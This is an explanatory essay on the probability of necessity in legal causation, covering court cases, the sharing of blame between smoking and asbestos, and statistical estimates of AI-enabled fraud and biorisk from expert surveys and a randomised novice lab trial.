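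|---|---|---|
| Trial: events per 1,000 with the factor | 16 | 18 |
| Trial: events per 1,000 without it | 14 | 8 |
| Records: events per 1,000 who chose it | 2 | 24 |
| Records: events per 1,000 who avoided it | 28 | 2 |
| FAR from the trial alone | 0.125 | 0.56 |
| FAR from the records alone | −13 | 0.92 |
| PN from both, under monotonicity | 1 | 0.42 |

If nobody had an unmonitored model, the trial implies 16 frauds among 2,000 people. Those who avoided the model committed 2 of them, so the people who chose it would have committed the other 14 without it. They committed 24 with it, so the model was necessary for 10 of the 24. Estimates from the trial alone and from the records alone both put that share above one half, but the correct share is below it. The people who chose the model were much more inclined to fraud even without it.

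Estimating PN for a real fraud requires both a trial that assigns access to a model, which measures the model's average effect on participants, and records of real misuse, which show what happens among people who seek the model out. Both are hard to get. The trial has to sample the same population as the records, but volunteers doing a harmless substitute task are not a sample of would-be criminals. And users can run a model with open weights on their own computers, which leaves the developer with no record of the misuse.

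### "But for" and "more probable than not"

In an English civil suit, the claimant normally has to show that he would not have suffered the damage but for the defendant's wrongful conduct. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, or "more probable than not", which requires a probability of necessity (PN) above one half. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes PN as a statistical version of the "but for" test.

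Before that, a court may ask whether the product can cause this kind of harm. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, illustrate the two stages with a 2014 case in which more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The court found that the claimants had not established "general causation" for doses of 10 to 40 mg, though it was willing to consider it for 80 mg. They also failed to establish "specific causation", that the drug had caused diabetes in the particular women whose cases the court examined. Drug trials test for general causation, while PN concerns specific causation.

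When courts ask whether the risk ratio is above 2, they take a shortcut from whether the drug can cause death to whether it caused this particular death. This doubling rule is valid for accepting a claim if exogeneity holds and the ratio is reliable and applies to people like the claimant. It is valid for rejecting a claim only if monotonicity also holds.

In *Bounding Causes of Effects With Mediators*, Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2022) describe a medicine that raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds. Ann took it and is healthy. If the medicine helps one child in three and makes no difference to the others, the chance that it helped Ann (PN) is one half. But if it helps two children in three and harms the third, it certainly helped Ann. The risk ratio is 2 in both cases. If the event were an injury, a slightly lower ratio would defeat the claim even though PN might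 be close to 1.

Self-selection can make the rule fail in both directions. In the drug trial, the ratio is only 1.14, so a court applying the rule would reject a claim that is certainly correct. In the fraud example, the trial's ratio is 2.25, so the court would accept a claim that is probably wrong.

### Liability without a doubled risk

A claimant can also win with a ratio far below 2, as happened in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). Enid Costello had worked from 1966 to 1984 for a company that made steel drums, mostly in an office, and later died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos nearly always causes. The company had wrongfully exposed her to small amounts of asbestos dust, but everyone breathes some asbestos in ordinary air. The trial judge found that her work had raised her risk from 24 to 28.39 cases per million, a ratio of about 1.18, which gives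 a PN of 0.15 under exogeneity and monotonicity. He dismissed the claim, but the Court of Appeal reversed his decision and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal.

The Supreme Court applied a special rule, under which anyone who wrongfully and materially increased a person's risk of mesothelioma is liable for all of the damage if the disease develops. It did not find that the work had probably caused the cancer. Judges had created this exception in 2002 because medical science cannot identify which fibres cause a tumour, so victims could never pass the "but for" test. Lord Phillips, one of the judges in the 2011 case, imagined four negligent employers, each responsible for a quarter of a worker's exposure. Each has a 25% chance of having caused the disease, so all four would escape liability under the ordinary test.

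Lord Phillips accepted the logic of the doubling rule and saw a place for it in cases about some diseases other than mesothelioma. But he called a ratio just above 2 a "tenuous basis" for concluding that the statistically probable cause was the actual cause. He thought the statistics on mesothelioma were too weak to use, partly because the disease appears decades after exposure and partly because scientists had abandoned the theory that a single fibre causes it. Lord Rodger added that statistics can show only that an exposure probably caused a person's illness, while the court usually has to decide what actually happened.

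The decision therefore shows that a legal system can hold somebody liable without establishing causation, not that a ratio of 1.18 is enough to establish it. A court might see a similar reason to relax the test if an attacker had used several AI models and nobody could tell which one had provided the decisive help. Relaxing the test would be a policy about who should bear the loss, so a low PN would not be an argument against it.

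### Choosing the comparison group

One argument in the mesothelioma case concerned a town with three blue taxis and one yellow one. A taxi knocks somebody down, and nobody sees its colour. A US judge had argued that it would be wrong to hold the blue company liable just because it owns 75% of the taxis. Lord Phillips thought the drivers' competence and the companies' accident records would matter much more than the number of taxis.

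*The Swine Flu Vaccine and Guillain-Barré Syndrome* (Freedman and Stark, 1999) makes a related objection to the doubling rule. After the American vaccinations of 1976–77, the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing illness, rose to between 4.0 and 7.8 times its usual level for six weeks, according to NEJM Clinician. That implies a FAR of 0.75 to 0.87, so a vaccinated patient who fell ill in those weeks would easily pass the test. But Freedman and Stark argue that a court must also consider how individuals differ. Tian and Pearl take them to mean that the right probability is the one for people who share the claimant's characteristics.

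The choice of group can decide the case. Suppose that people with previous convictions committed 12 of the 24 frauds in the earlier example, and that 11 of those 12 would have happened without the model. Three of the other 12 would also have happened without it. PN is then 0.08 for a fraudster with a previous conviction and 0.75 for one without, but 0.42 for the whole group.

Tian and Pearl reply that this argument has no natural stopping point. Once a court knew every relevant detail about a claimant, PN would be either 0 or 1. They think that lawmakers who wrote "more probable than not" wanted courts to use only the most specific characteristics for which reliable data exist. Unlike an average effect, PN also accounts for the fact that the claimant was exposed and suffered the injury.

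This answer is reasonable, and a court could hardly do otherwise, but it makes PN depend on which data exist and who has them. A company that runs its model on its own servers knows far more about the users than a claimant does, and could disclose only the characteristics that make its model look unnecessary to the harm.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

The statistician Philip Dawid had a more basic objection. PN depends on how many people would die with a drug and live without it, but nobody can observe both outcomes in the same person. Pearl's *Comment* (2000) quotes Dawid's warning that researchers' conclusions may depend on assumptions about such quantities that they can't check by observation.

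Pearl answers that observations can contradict some of these assumptions. Comparing a trial with records can show that exogeneity or monotonicity is false, as in the range check above. He also argues that Dawid's warning is self-defeating, because if a conclusion has practical consequences, we can use them to test the assumptions behind it, and if it has none, a mistake does no harm.

His example is a headache that goes away after someone takes aspirin. He interprets the claim that aspirin cured it as a prediction that aspirin will help the same person next time. Researchers could test this prediction by following people through several headaches, provided the people do not change.

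Pearl is right that the assumptions can be tested to some extent, though data can pass the range check even when monotonicity is false. The aspirin argument is less helpful in court because Mr A's death, unlike a headache, cannot happen again without the drug. A verdict has large practical consequences for both sides, but later events may never show whether it was correct.

Dawid has since moved closer to Pearl. Dawid and Musio argue that counterfactuals are needed to analyse what caused a particular death, though not to predict what a drug will do. They still consider the answers partly arbitrary, and think that knowing more about a case can reduce the arbitrariness but not in general remove it. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) expresses the remaining uncertainty as a range for the probability of causation. Pearl (2015), in *Causes of Effects and Effects of Causes*,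 is more hopeful that combined data can sometimes narrow the range enough to meet a legal standard. Dawid and Pearl now disagree about how often real data will be as informative as the invented data on Mr A, rather than about whether PN makes sense.

### Proving causation against an AI developer

Somebody suing an AI developer for negligence has to prove at least that the developer's fault led the model to produce a certain output and that the output led to the harm. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made the first link easier to prove. The claimant would have had to show that the developer had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output had led to the damage. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the output, unless the developer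 could rebut this. For systems outside the "high-risk" category, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers AI software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026 and has its own presumptions for technically complex cases. But it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it may not cover some open-weights releases.

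A presumption can decide a case without changing PN. If the two links are independent and each has a PN of 0.7, the PN for the whole chain is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and the claimant falls just short of the required 0.5. If the court presumes the first link, the claimant has to prove only the second, and 0.7 is enough.

Evidence about intermediate steps, such as records of what a model told its user, is better at clearing a defendant than at convicting one. In Ann's case, Dawid and colleagues calculate that confirming any number of similar steps between the medicine and her recovery would raise the lower bound on PN only from 0.5 to 0.58, and that no chain of confirmed steps could raise it above two thirds. One missing step can bring PN down to 0. Likewise, if the logs show that a model refused to help an attacker and he got nothing from it, the model did not cause the attack, but even if they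 show that it helped him, he might still have found the same help elsewhere.

In September 2025, US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under federal product-liability rules. People already bring such suits under state law, and causation is one of the main points in dispute. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that its chatbot ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him information about methods. In its November reply, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

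OpenAI's point about his earlier thoughts concerns self-selection. Teenagers already in distress may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so a higher suicide rate among its heavy users would not show that it caused any of the deaths. The higher rate would not rule that out either, since a chatbot could be the decisive factor for somebody already at risk. Tian and Pearl's method would require a trial that assigned vulnerable teenagers to use the chatbot or not, which no ethics board would approve. A court in such a case has to rely on the conversations and on what witnesses and experts can say about one person.

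## Lung cancer after smoking and asbestos

When an event has two suspected causes, their probabilities of necessity (PNs) can add up to more than 100%. Suppose that a man smoked for years, worked with asbestos and then developed lung cancer. PN is about 0.85 for the smoking and 0.79 for the asbestos. These figures can't be shares of the blame, because they add up to 1.64, yet neither of them is wrong. They come from four risks of lung cancer among men in Telemark, a county in Norway:

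| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 0.12% | 0.67% |
| Smoker | 0.95% | 4.51% |

### Why the figures overlap

Of 10,000 men with both exposures, 451 develop cancer. If they had not smoked, 67 would have developed it, so smoking was necessary for 384 of the 451 cancers (0.85). If they had smoked but avoided asbestos, 95 would have developed it, so asbestos was necessary for 356 (0.79). With neither exposure, 12 would have developed it, so the joint PN, the probability that the cancer would not have occurred if both factors had been absent, is 439/451, or 0.97. As before, these calculations assume exogeneity and monotonicity.

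Adding 384 to 356 gives 740 cancers, but only 451 men have cancer. Many of the cancers needed both exposures, so removing either one would have prevented them. The sum counts each of these cancers twice, once for smoking and once for asbestos, but each counts only once in the joint PN, which cannot exceed 1.

The more factors an event needs, the larger the sum of their PNs can be. If a fire needed a match, oxygen and dry wood, each has a PN of 1 and the sum is 3. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, conclude that the sum of such fractions "has no upper limit". They report that in the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was due to people's work. Critics wrongly objected that much less than 40% was left over after adding up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and so on. One cancer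 can have several causes, so the same case can count towards more than one percentage. It would be the same mistake to argue that an open release cannot have been necessary for more than 30% of AI disasters because weak oversight was necessary for 70%.

### Sharing out the responsibility

A court or an insurer may still want shares that add up to 100%, for example to divide the cost of compensation between a tobacco company and an employer. Luo and colleagues calculate such shares by first sorting people into causal types, as in the four-type scheme for a single factor. Two factors can be present or absent in four combinations, and each combination either produces cancer or does not, which makes 16 types. Assuming monotonicity for both exposures leaves six. One of those types never gets cancer, so a man with cancer must belong to one of the other five.

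| Type | Gets cancer if he has | Men out of 451 | Smoking's share | Asbestos's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergistic | both exposures | 301–356 | half | half |
| Smoking-only | smoked | 28–83 | all | none |
| Asbestos-only | worked with asbestos | 0–55 | none | all |
| Parallel | either exposure | 0–55 | half | half |
| Doomed | neither, one or both | 12 | none | none |

The last two columns show how responsibility for a man's cancer is shared. A factor that played no part gets none, a factor that acted alone gets all of it, and two active factors get half each. Nobody knows which type a particular man belongs to, so Luo and colleagues average the shares over the types, weighted by how common each type is among men like him.

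The four risks give only a range for how common most of the types are. Pearce and Greenland (2022) explain why with a group of two people. Suppose either smoking or asbestos alone would give the first person the disease, while the second would get it only from both together. Then half the group falls ill with either exposure alone, and everyone does with both. The risks would be the same if the first person were susceptible only to smoking and the second only to asbestos.

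The uncertainty about types doesn't affect the shares. In both versions of the group, equal sharing makes each exposure responsible for one of the two cases. Among the 451 men, each extra parallel case comes with one extra synergistic case, one fewer smoking-only case and one fewer asbestos-only case. Smoking gains half of each of the two extra cases and loses one whole smoking-only case, so its share stays the same.

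The result is a short formula. Write pSA for the risk with both exposures, pS for smoking alone, pA for asbestos alone and p0 for neither. Then

smoking's share = (pSA + pS − pA − p0) / (2 × pSA)

asbestos's share = (pSA + pA − pS − p0) / (2 × pSA)

background share = p0 / pSA

For Telemark, smoking's share is (4.51 + 0.95 − 0.67 − 0.12)/9.02, or 51.77%. Asbestos's share is 45.57%, and background factors such as genes account for the remaining 2.66%. The formula averages the effect of smoking with and without asbestos, which makes it a simple case of the Shapley value, which extends equal sharing to any number of contributors. The shares can also be calculated from the PNs. The sum of the two PNs exceeds the joint PN by 0.67, and each factor's share is its PN minus half of that excess.

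The method assumes exogeneity and monotonicity, and that neither exposure affects the other. The last assumption would fail if smoking made men more likely to take jobs with asbestos.

### What depends on the rule and what depends on the data

If the assumptions hold, the four risks determine the three PNs, the number of doomed men and the ranges for the other types. They don't determine how two active causes should share responsibility, so splitting it equally is a choice. Luo and colleagues show how much this choice matters by trying other rules on the same data. One rule reserves part of the responsibility for background factors even when the exposures were active, and gives smoking 33%, asbestos 30% and the background 37%. Another counts an employer's negligence as worse than smoking, and raises asbestos's share to 56–57%. That share is a range because it depends on the unknown mix of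 types, which cancels out under equal sharing.

PN for asbestos is 0.79 under all of these rules, while its share ranges from 30% to 57%. The rule aimed at employers gives asbestos a fifth of the responsibility for cancers that smoking alone would have caused. The resulting share no longer measures causation, though a legislator might have good reasons to penalise dangerous workplaces in that way. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to experts in the law or whatever field is involved.

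Still, equal sharing takes into account the risk from asbestos alone, which does not affect PN for asbestos. That PN compares only the risk with both exposures to the risk with smoking alone. In an invented variant, Luo and colleagues raise the risk from asbestos alone from 0.67% to 4.00% and keep the other three risks the same. PN for asbestos is still 0.79, but asbestos's share under equal sharing rises from 46% to 82%. PN for smoking falls to 0.11, since most of the men would now have developed cancer without smoking.

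The Telemark figures are themselves doubtful, because they seem to be a forecast rather than a count of real cancers. Hilt, Langård and colleagues (1986), in *Previous asbestos exposure and smoking habits in the county of Telemark, Norway*, sent questionnaires to men aged 40 and over, and estimated that about 270 cases of lung cancer "can be expected" among them over the next ten years. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures*, list the numbers of cases behind the four risks as 6, 5, 118 and 141, which also add up to 270. If the risks are a forecast, the large overlap between smoking and asbestos partly reflects what the forecasters assumed about how the two combine.

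Other studies disagree about the size of the overlap. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* reports a 1979 study of American insulation workers in which asbestos multiplied the risk by about 5, smoking by about 11 and the two together by about 53. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* pools the results of several studies, and for those that followed groups of people over time it gives ratios of 2.72 for asbestos, 6.42 for smoking and 8.90 for both. Applying the same formulas to all three sets of figures gives:

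| Data | PN, smoking | PN, asbestos | Joint PN | Equal shares (smoking, asbestos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemark | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 52%, 46% |
| US insulation workers | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 54%, 44% |
| Pooled studies | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 65%, 24% |

On the first two sets of figures, the "more probable than not" test would easily go against an employer who had exposed a smoker to asbestos. On the pooled figures it would go in his favour, because PN for asbestos is well below one half. The pooled ratios are themselves uncertain (the one for both exposures could be anything from 6 to 13). The disagreement between the sets of figures affects the employer more than any of Luo and colleagues' sharing rules.

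### When equal shares look wrong

Rothman and Greenland describe a trait called yellow shanks, which a chicken develops only if it has certain genes and eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and calls it genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds white corn and others yellow, and concludes that diet causes the trait. Rothman and Greenland see "no reasonable way" to divide the causation between genes and diet. Equal sharing assigns half to genes and half to diet on both farms, which is easy to calculate but would not help either farmer understand why his birds differ.

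Luo and colleagues' rule looks worse when one necessary factor is very rare and the other is common. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, consider an event that requires both a one-in-a-billion fault and a condition present one time in ten. The rule would give each half of the responsibility. A version of the Shapley value that accounts for how often each factor occurs gives the fault about 0.55. Haghighat and Janzing prefer 0.9, which they get by measuring rarity on a logarithmic scale. The event has a probability of one in ten billion, which is ten factors of ten, and nine of those come from the fault.

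Rarity is a poor guide to fault, though an engineer looking for what went wrong would surely side with Haghighat and Janzing, just as people blame a fire on the match rather than the oxygen. If nine in ten AI companies neglected oversight, weak oversight would be routine and would get almost none of the responsibility, however negligent the companies were.

Equal sharing also depends on how the factors are counted. Haghighat and Janzing point out that splitting the routine condition into two necessary parts changes the Shapley value of the fault. Suppose a disaster needed both an open release and weak oversight, so each gets half. If a lawyer describes the weak oversight as two failures, one by the company and one by the regulator, and the disaster needed both, the release's share falls to a third, although its PN is still 1.

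### An open release and weak oversight

An invented AI case has the same structure. Its two factors are an open-weights release and weak oversight, and the table shows the annual risk of a disaster for each combination.

| | Strong oversight | Weak oversight |
|---|---|---|
| No open release | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Open release | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Suppose there was an open release, oversight was weak and the disaster happened. PN is 1 − 0.2/1.0 = 0.8 for the release, 1 − 0.3/1.0 = 0.7 for weak oversight and 1 − 0.1/1.0 = 0.9 for the two jointly. Out of 100 such disasters, 10 would have happened without either factor, and between 60 and 70 needed both. Equal sharing attributes (1.0 + 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1)/2 = 50% to the release, 40% to weak oversight and 10% to the background.

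| Question | Release | Weak oversight | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that this disaster would not have happened without the factor? | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| By how many percentage points would removing the factor cut the annual risk? | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| How much of the bill does the factor bear if active causes share equally? | 50% | 40% | 90% |

The first two rows match only because the risk with both factors happens to be 1%.

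A court applying the "but for" test needs the first row, and could find both the company and whoever was responsible for the oversight liable. The third row is useful only afterwards, for dividing the damages. Some courts do not divide them, and in the mesothelioma case the employer was liable for everything. Reading the 50% as a forecast would be a serious mistake, because stopping the release would have prevented 80% of such disasters. *Pivoting from decomposing correlates to developing solutions* gives a similar warning about health statistics that divide outcomes among factors using weights that add up to 100%. It accepts such weights for compiling rankings, but says they reflect value judgements and are unsuitable as a basis for policy.

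The second row is the one to use when deciding what to fix first. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses the lung cancer figures to show that relying on ratios can lead us to prioritize the wrong people. Keeping asbestos away from 10,000 smokers would prevent 356 cancers, while doing the same for 10,000 non-smokers would prevent only 55. But PN for asbestos is slightly higher among non-smokers who get cancer (0.82) than among smokers who do (0.79). In the AI case, cancelling the release cuts the annual risk by 0.8 points if oversight is weak but by only 0.2 if it is strong, so the benefit of restricting open weights depends on what regulators do.

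One can also report the interaction separately instead of dividing it. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* splits the insulation workers' risk of 53 into 1 for the background, 10 for smoking, 4 for asbestos and 38 for the combination. The same method splits the 1.0% risk of an AI disaster into 0.1 percentage points for the background, 0.2 for the release, 0.1 for weak oversight and 0.6 for the combination. These figures add up without a sharing rule, and they show clearly that most of the danger comes from having both factors at once.

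The assumption that neither factor affects the other is harder to defend for AI than for lung cancer, because strong oversight might have stopped the company from releasing the weights. If strong oversight would certainly have stopped the release, it would have cut the risk from 1.0% to 0.1% instead of 0.3%. PN for weak oversight would then be 0.9 rather than 0.7, which is higher than the PN of 0.8 for the release.

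## An AI-enabled epidemic in expert forecasts

Applying these measures to a real AI danger requires values for p1 and p0. Researchers who study whether AI could help someone start an epidemic have asked experts for these probabilities or estimated them step by step, because nobody can simulate the world with and without an AI model the way climate scientists simulate summers with and without emissions. These researchers have also run laboratory trials on one of the steps.

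### A survey of experts

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in forecasting tournaments. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The researchers asked how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

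The experts then considered 13 scenarios in which AI reached a certain level of ability by early 2026. Their median forecast rose to 1.5% for the scenario in which AI did as well as a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. Some other scenarios had effects of similar size, and the generalists gave similar answers.

If the factor is this capability, p1 is 1.5% and p0 is 0.3%. Under exogeneity and monotonicity,

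PN = 1 − 0.3/1.5 = 0.8

PS = (0.015 − 0.003)/(1 − 0.003) = 0.012

If AI has the capability and such an epidemic happens in 2028, there is an 80% chance that it would not have happened without the capability. In a year with neither the capability nor an epidemic, introducing the capability would have a 1.2% chance of causing one. That is low as a probability of sufficiency but very large for a planner, since it means more than one extra epidemic of this size per century.

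The survey's forecasts can also be used to calculate PN and PS for missing safeguards. In another scenario, AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a certain virus, and the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. The forecast fell to 0.4% if AI companies both protected their models against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and were joined by a law requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. PN for the missing safeguards is therefore 1 − 0.4/1.25, or 0.68, and PS is about 0.0085. The 0.4% isn't comparable with the 1.5%, because they come from different scenarios.

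The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, includes closed weights among these measures in its summary of the results. The 0.68 applies to the lack of all the measures together, so it doesn't separate the risk from open weights from the risk from unscreened orders. The 0.68 also overlaps with the PN for the capability, which is 1 − 0.3/1.25, or 0.76, in this scenario, so the two add up to more than 1, as with smoking and asbestos.

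Monotonicity is doubtful here because AI may also help scientists detect an outbreak or develop a vaccine, so the PN of 0.8 may be only a lower bound.

A smaller problem is that 0.3% slightly overstates p0, because it is the experts' unconditional forecast and already allows for some chance that AI would gain the capability. If an expert put this chance at 5%, the risk without the capability would be (0.3 − 0.05 × 1.5)/0.95, or 0.24%, which would raise PN to 0.84. The correction is probably small, because most participants expected AI to reach this level only after 2030.

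### Forecasts under a condition and under an intervention

Exogeneity is a bigger problem. The experts forecast the risk given that AI passes the test, whereas PN depends on what would happen if the capability were removed and nothing else changed. If AI passed the test by early 2026, it progressed faster than most of the experts expected, and it is probably also better at other things that would help an attacker. An expert who hears that AI has passed the test should raise the forecast for all of these reasons, but only part of the increase reflects the capability's own effect.

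For example, suppose the risk is 1.5% in the worlds where AI passes the test, and would still be 0.9% in those worlds if somebody removed only this capability. PN would then be 1 − 0.9/1.5, or 0.4 instead of 0.8. The same problem arose with people who chose an unmonitored model, because they were more inclined to fraud even without it. Treating a test result as the factor makes the problem worse, because a company could train its model to fail the test without making anybody safer.

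The forecasts about safeguards are closer to what PN requires, because companies and governments can decide to introduce them. But a government that passes a screening law may be more careful about epidemics in other ways, or may have passed the law after a scare.

Researchers could ask directly about an intervention, such as what the risk would be in 2028 if every company had to remove the capability and nothing else changed. But such a forecast is nearly impossible to score, because the intervention will probably never happen. A forecast that depends on a test result can at least be compared with later events if AI passes the test.

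Williams and colleagues found that AI had passed the test by April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model matched a top team of virologists. Later that year, the same institute surveyed a new panel of 77 people (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The panel's median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition now also included outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. If the earlier answers had been a reliable guide to how people would react, the forecast should have been nearer 1.5%.

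The second panel may have been more sceptical than the first, or may have expected safeguards to work. But perhaps people react more strongly to an imagined breakthrough than to a real one that has had no visible consequences. If so, the ratio of 5 is too high, and so is the PN of 0.8.

### Medians and disagreement

The PN of 0.8 also comes from dividing one median by another, and the median expert on the first question need not be the median expert on the second. Here are three invented experts whose medians match those in the survey:

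| Expert | Risk without the capability | Risk with it | Risk ratio | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| C | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2 | 0.50 |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 2 | 0.50 |

The ratio of the medians is 5, but the median ratio is 2, and the median PN is 0.5. With other numbers, the error could be in the opposite direction. Calculating PN separately for each expert before summarising avoids the error and takes no extra work for anybody who has the individual answers.

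A court that trusted all three experts equally before the epidemic should afterwards give more weight to those who thought an epidemic more likely. C thought one five times as likely as B did, so the epidemic is evidence for C's view of the world. Weighting each PN by the expert's forecast for a world with the capability gives 0.64. Averaging the risks first gives the same result, 1 − 1.4/3.9 = 0.64.

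Real experts disagree more than these three. In the second panel, a quarter of the forecasts were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, a 200-fold difference. If the forecasters all agreed that the capability multiplied the risk by 5, they would all get a PN of 0.8. But PS would be 0.0002 at the lower figure and 0.04 at the higher one, so their disagreement would matter to a planner, who uses PS, but not to a court, which uses PN.

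### Estimating the risk step by step

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the research organisation GovAI, covers only epidemics that an individual or a very small group starts on purpose. Its model breaks the problem into six parameters: the number of people of various backgrounds, the share who could make a virus, the share whom the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

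In the scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus and helps them plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which gives a PN of 0.85 and a PS of 0.0085. The number of people able to do the technical work rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold, partly because Righetti assumes the newcomers are less likely than specialists to try.

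This approach partly solves the problem of conditional forecasts. Righetti changes only the parameters that AI is supposed to affect, so p1 and p0 are risks under an intervention, at least within the model. But any effect missing from the model counts as zero. For instance, the share of attackers whom the authorities stop is the same with and without AI, although AI might well help the police.

The results are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI capabilities and 0.15% to 13% with them. Most of the uncertain parameters are the same in both calculations. If attacks are more likely to start epidemics than Righetti thinks, for example, both risks are higher. The overlap between the ranges therefore doesn't imply that AI might make no difference. The risk with the AI capabilities is 7.5 times the risk without them at the low ends of the ranges and about 9 times at the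 high ends, so PN is close to 0.9 at both. This is only a rough check, and comparing the two risks within each run of the simulation would be better.

Six experts and five generalist forecasters reviewed the report and made their own estimates. The table compares their medians with the other figures, assuming exogeneity and monotonicity throughout.

| Estimate | Factor | p0 | p1 | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
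| Williams and colleagues | AI matches top virologists on the test | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| Williams and colleagues | No safeguards | 0.4% | 1.25% | 0.68 | 0.0085 |
| Righetti | AI teaches laboratory skills and planning | 0.15% | 1.0% | 0.85 | 0.0085 |
| Righetti's reviewers | AI teaches laboratory skills and planning | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.83 | 0.005 |

The agreement on a PN of 0.80 to 0.85 for AI capabilities is weaker evidence than it seems, because Righetti also co-authored the survey and drew on forecasting data for the model. The events also differ, since the survey was not limited to deliberate attacks by individuals. If laboratory accidents and government programmes added another 0.3 percentage points of risk, with or without AI, Righetti's figures would give a PN of 0.85/1.3, or about 0.65, for an epidemic of unknown origin. If investigators traced the epidemic to a lone attacker,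 PN would return to 0.85.

### A trial with novices

All of these estimates assume that AI can teach people laboratory skills they would otherwise lack. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes it as the largest and longest in-person trial on AI and biology. (Active Site is the non-profit organisation that ran it.)

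Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models' safety filters were off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

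Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The probability of necessity (PN) here is the chance that a participant who succeeded with AI would have failed without it. The researchers assigned AI at random, so exogeneity holds. The estimated ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is below 1, so the lower bound on PN is 0. At the top of the confidence interval, the ratio is 2.62, which gives a FAR of 0.62. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that AI was more likely than not necessary for these successes.

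Without monotonicity, PN could be anything from 0 to 1, even if the two percentages were exact. All four people who succeeded with AI might have failed without it, if AI also caused a slightly larger number of people to fail who would have succeeded with the internet alone.

There is some evidence for this. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Somebody who followed that advice could have done worse than somebody who watched a good video, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

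Hong and colleagues also pooled results from all the tasks in an analysis they chose after seeing the data. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Under monotonicity, the central estimate implies a PN of 0.3. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Some of its members might have finished with twelve weeks instead of eight, so PN depends on the deadline here too.

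Even a precise trial of this kind could not provide the PN for an epidemic. It measures whether AI helps a volunteer complete laboratory tasks, while an epidemic also requires somebody who wants to cause one and an attack that succeeds. AI could affect those other steps without improving anybody's laboratory skills, or could help people who are already experts. One of the trial's organisers notes in an article for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that the trial directly covers only one kind of threat. The organiser adds that trials like this may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, because many participants are slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40% of them never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped the AI find the mistake.

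### How the trial changed the forecasts

Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict the results before they came out. The median predictions were much too high, especially for the group with AI:

| | Completed the core tasks, internet only | Completed the core tasks, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Generalist forecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
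| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

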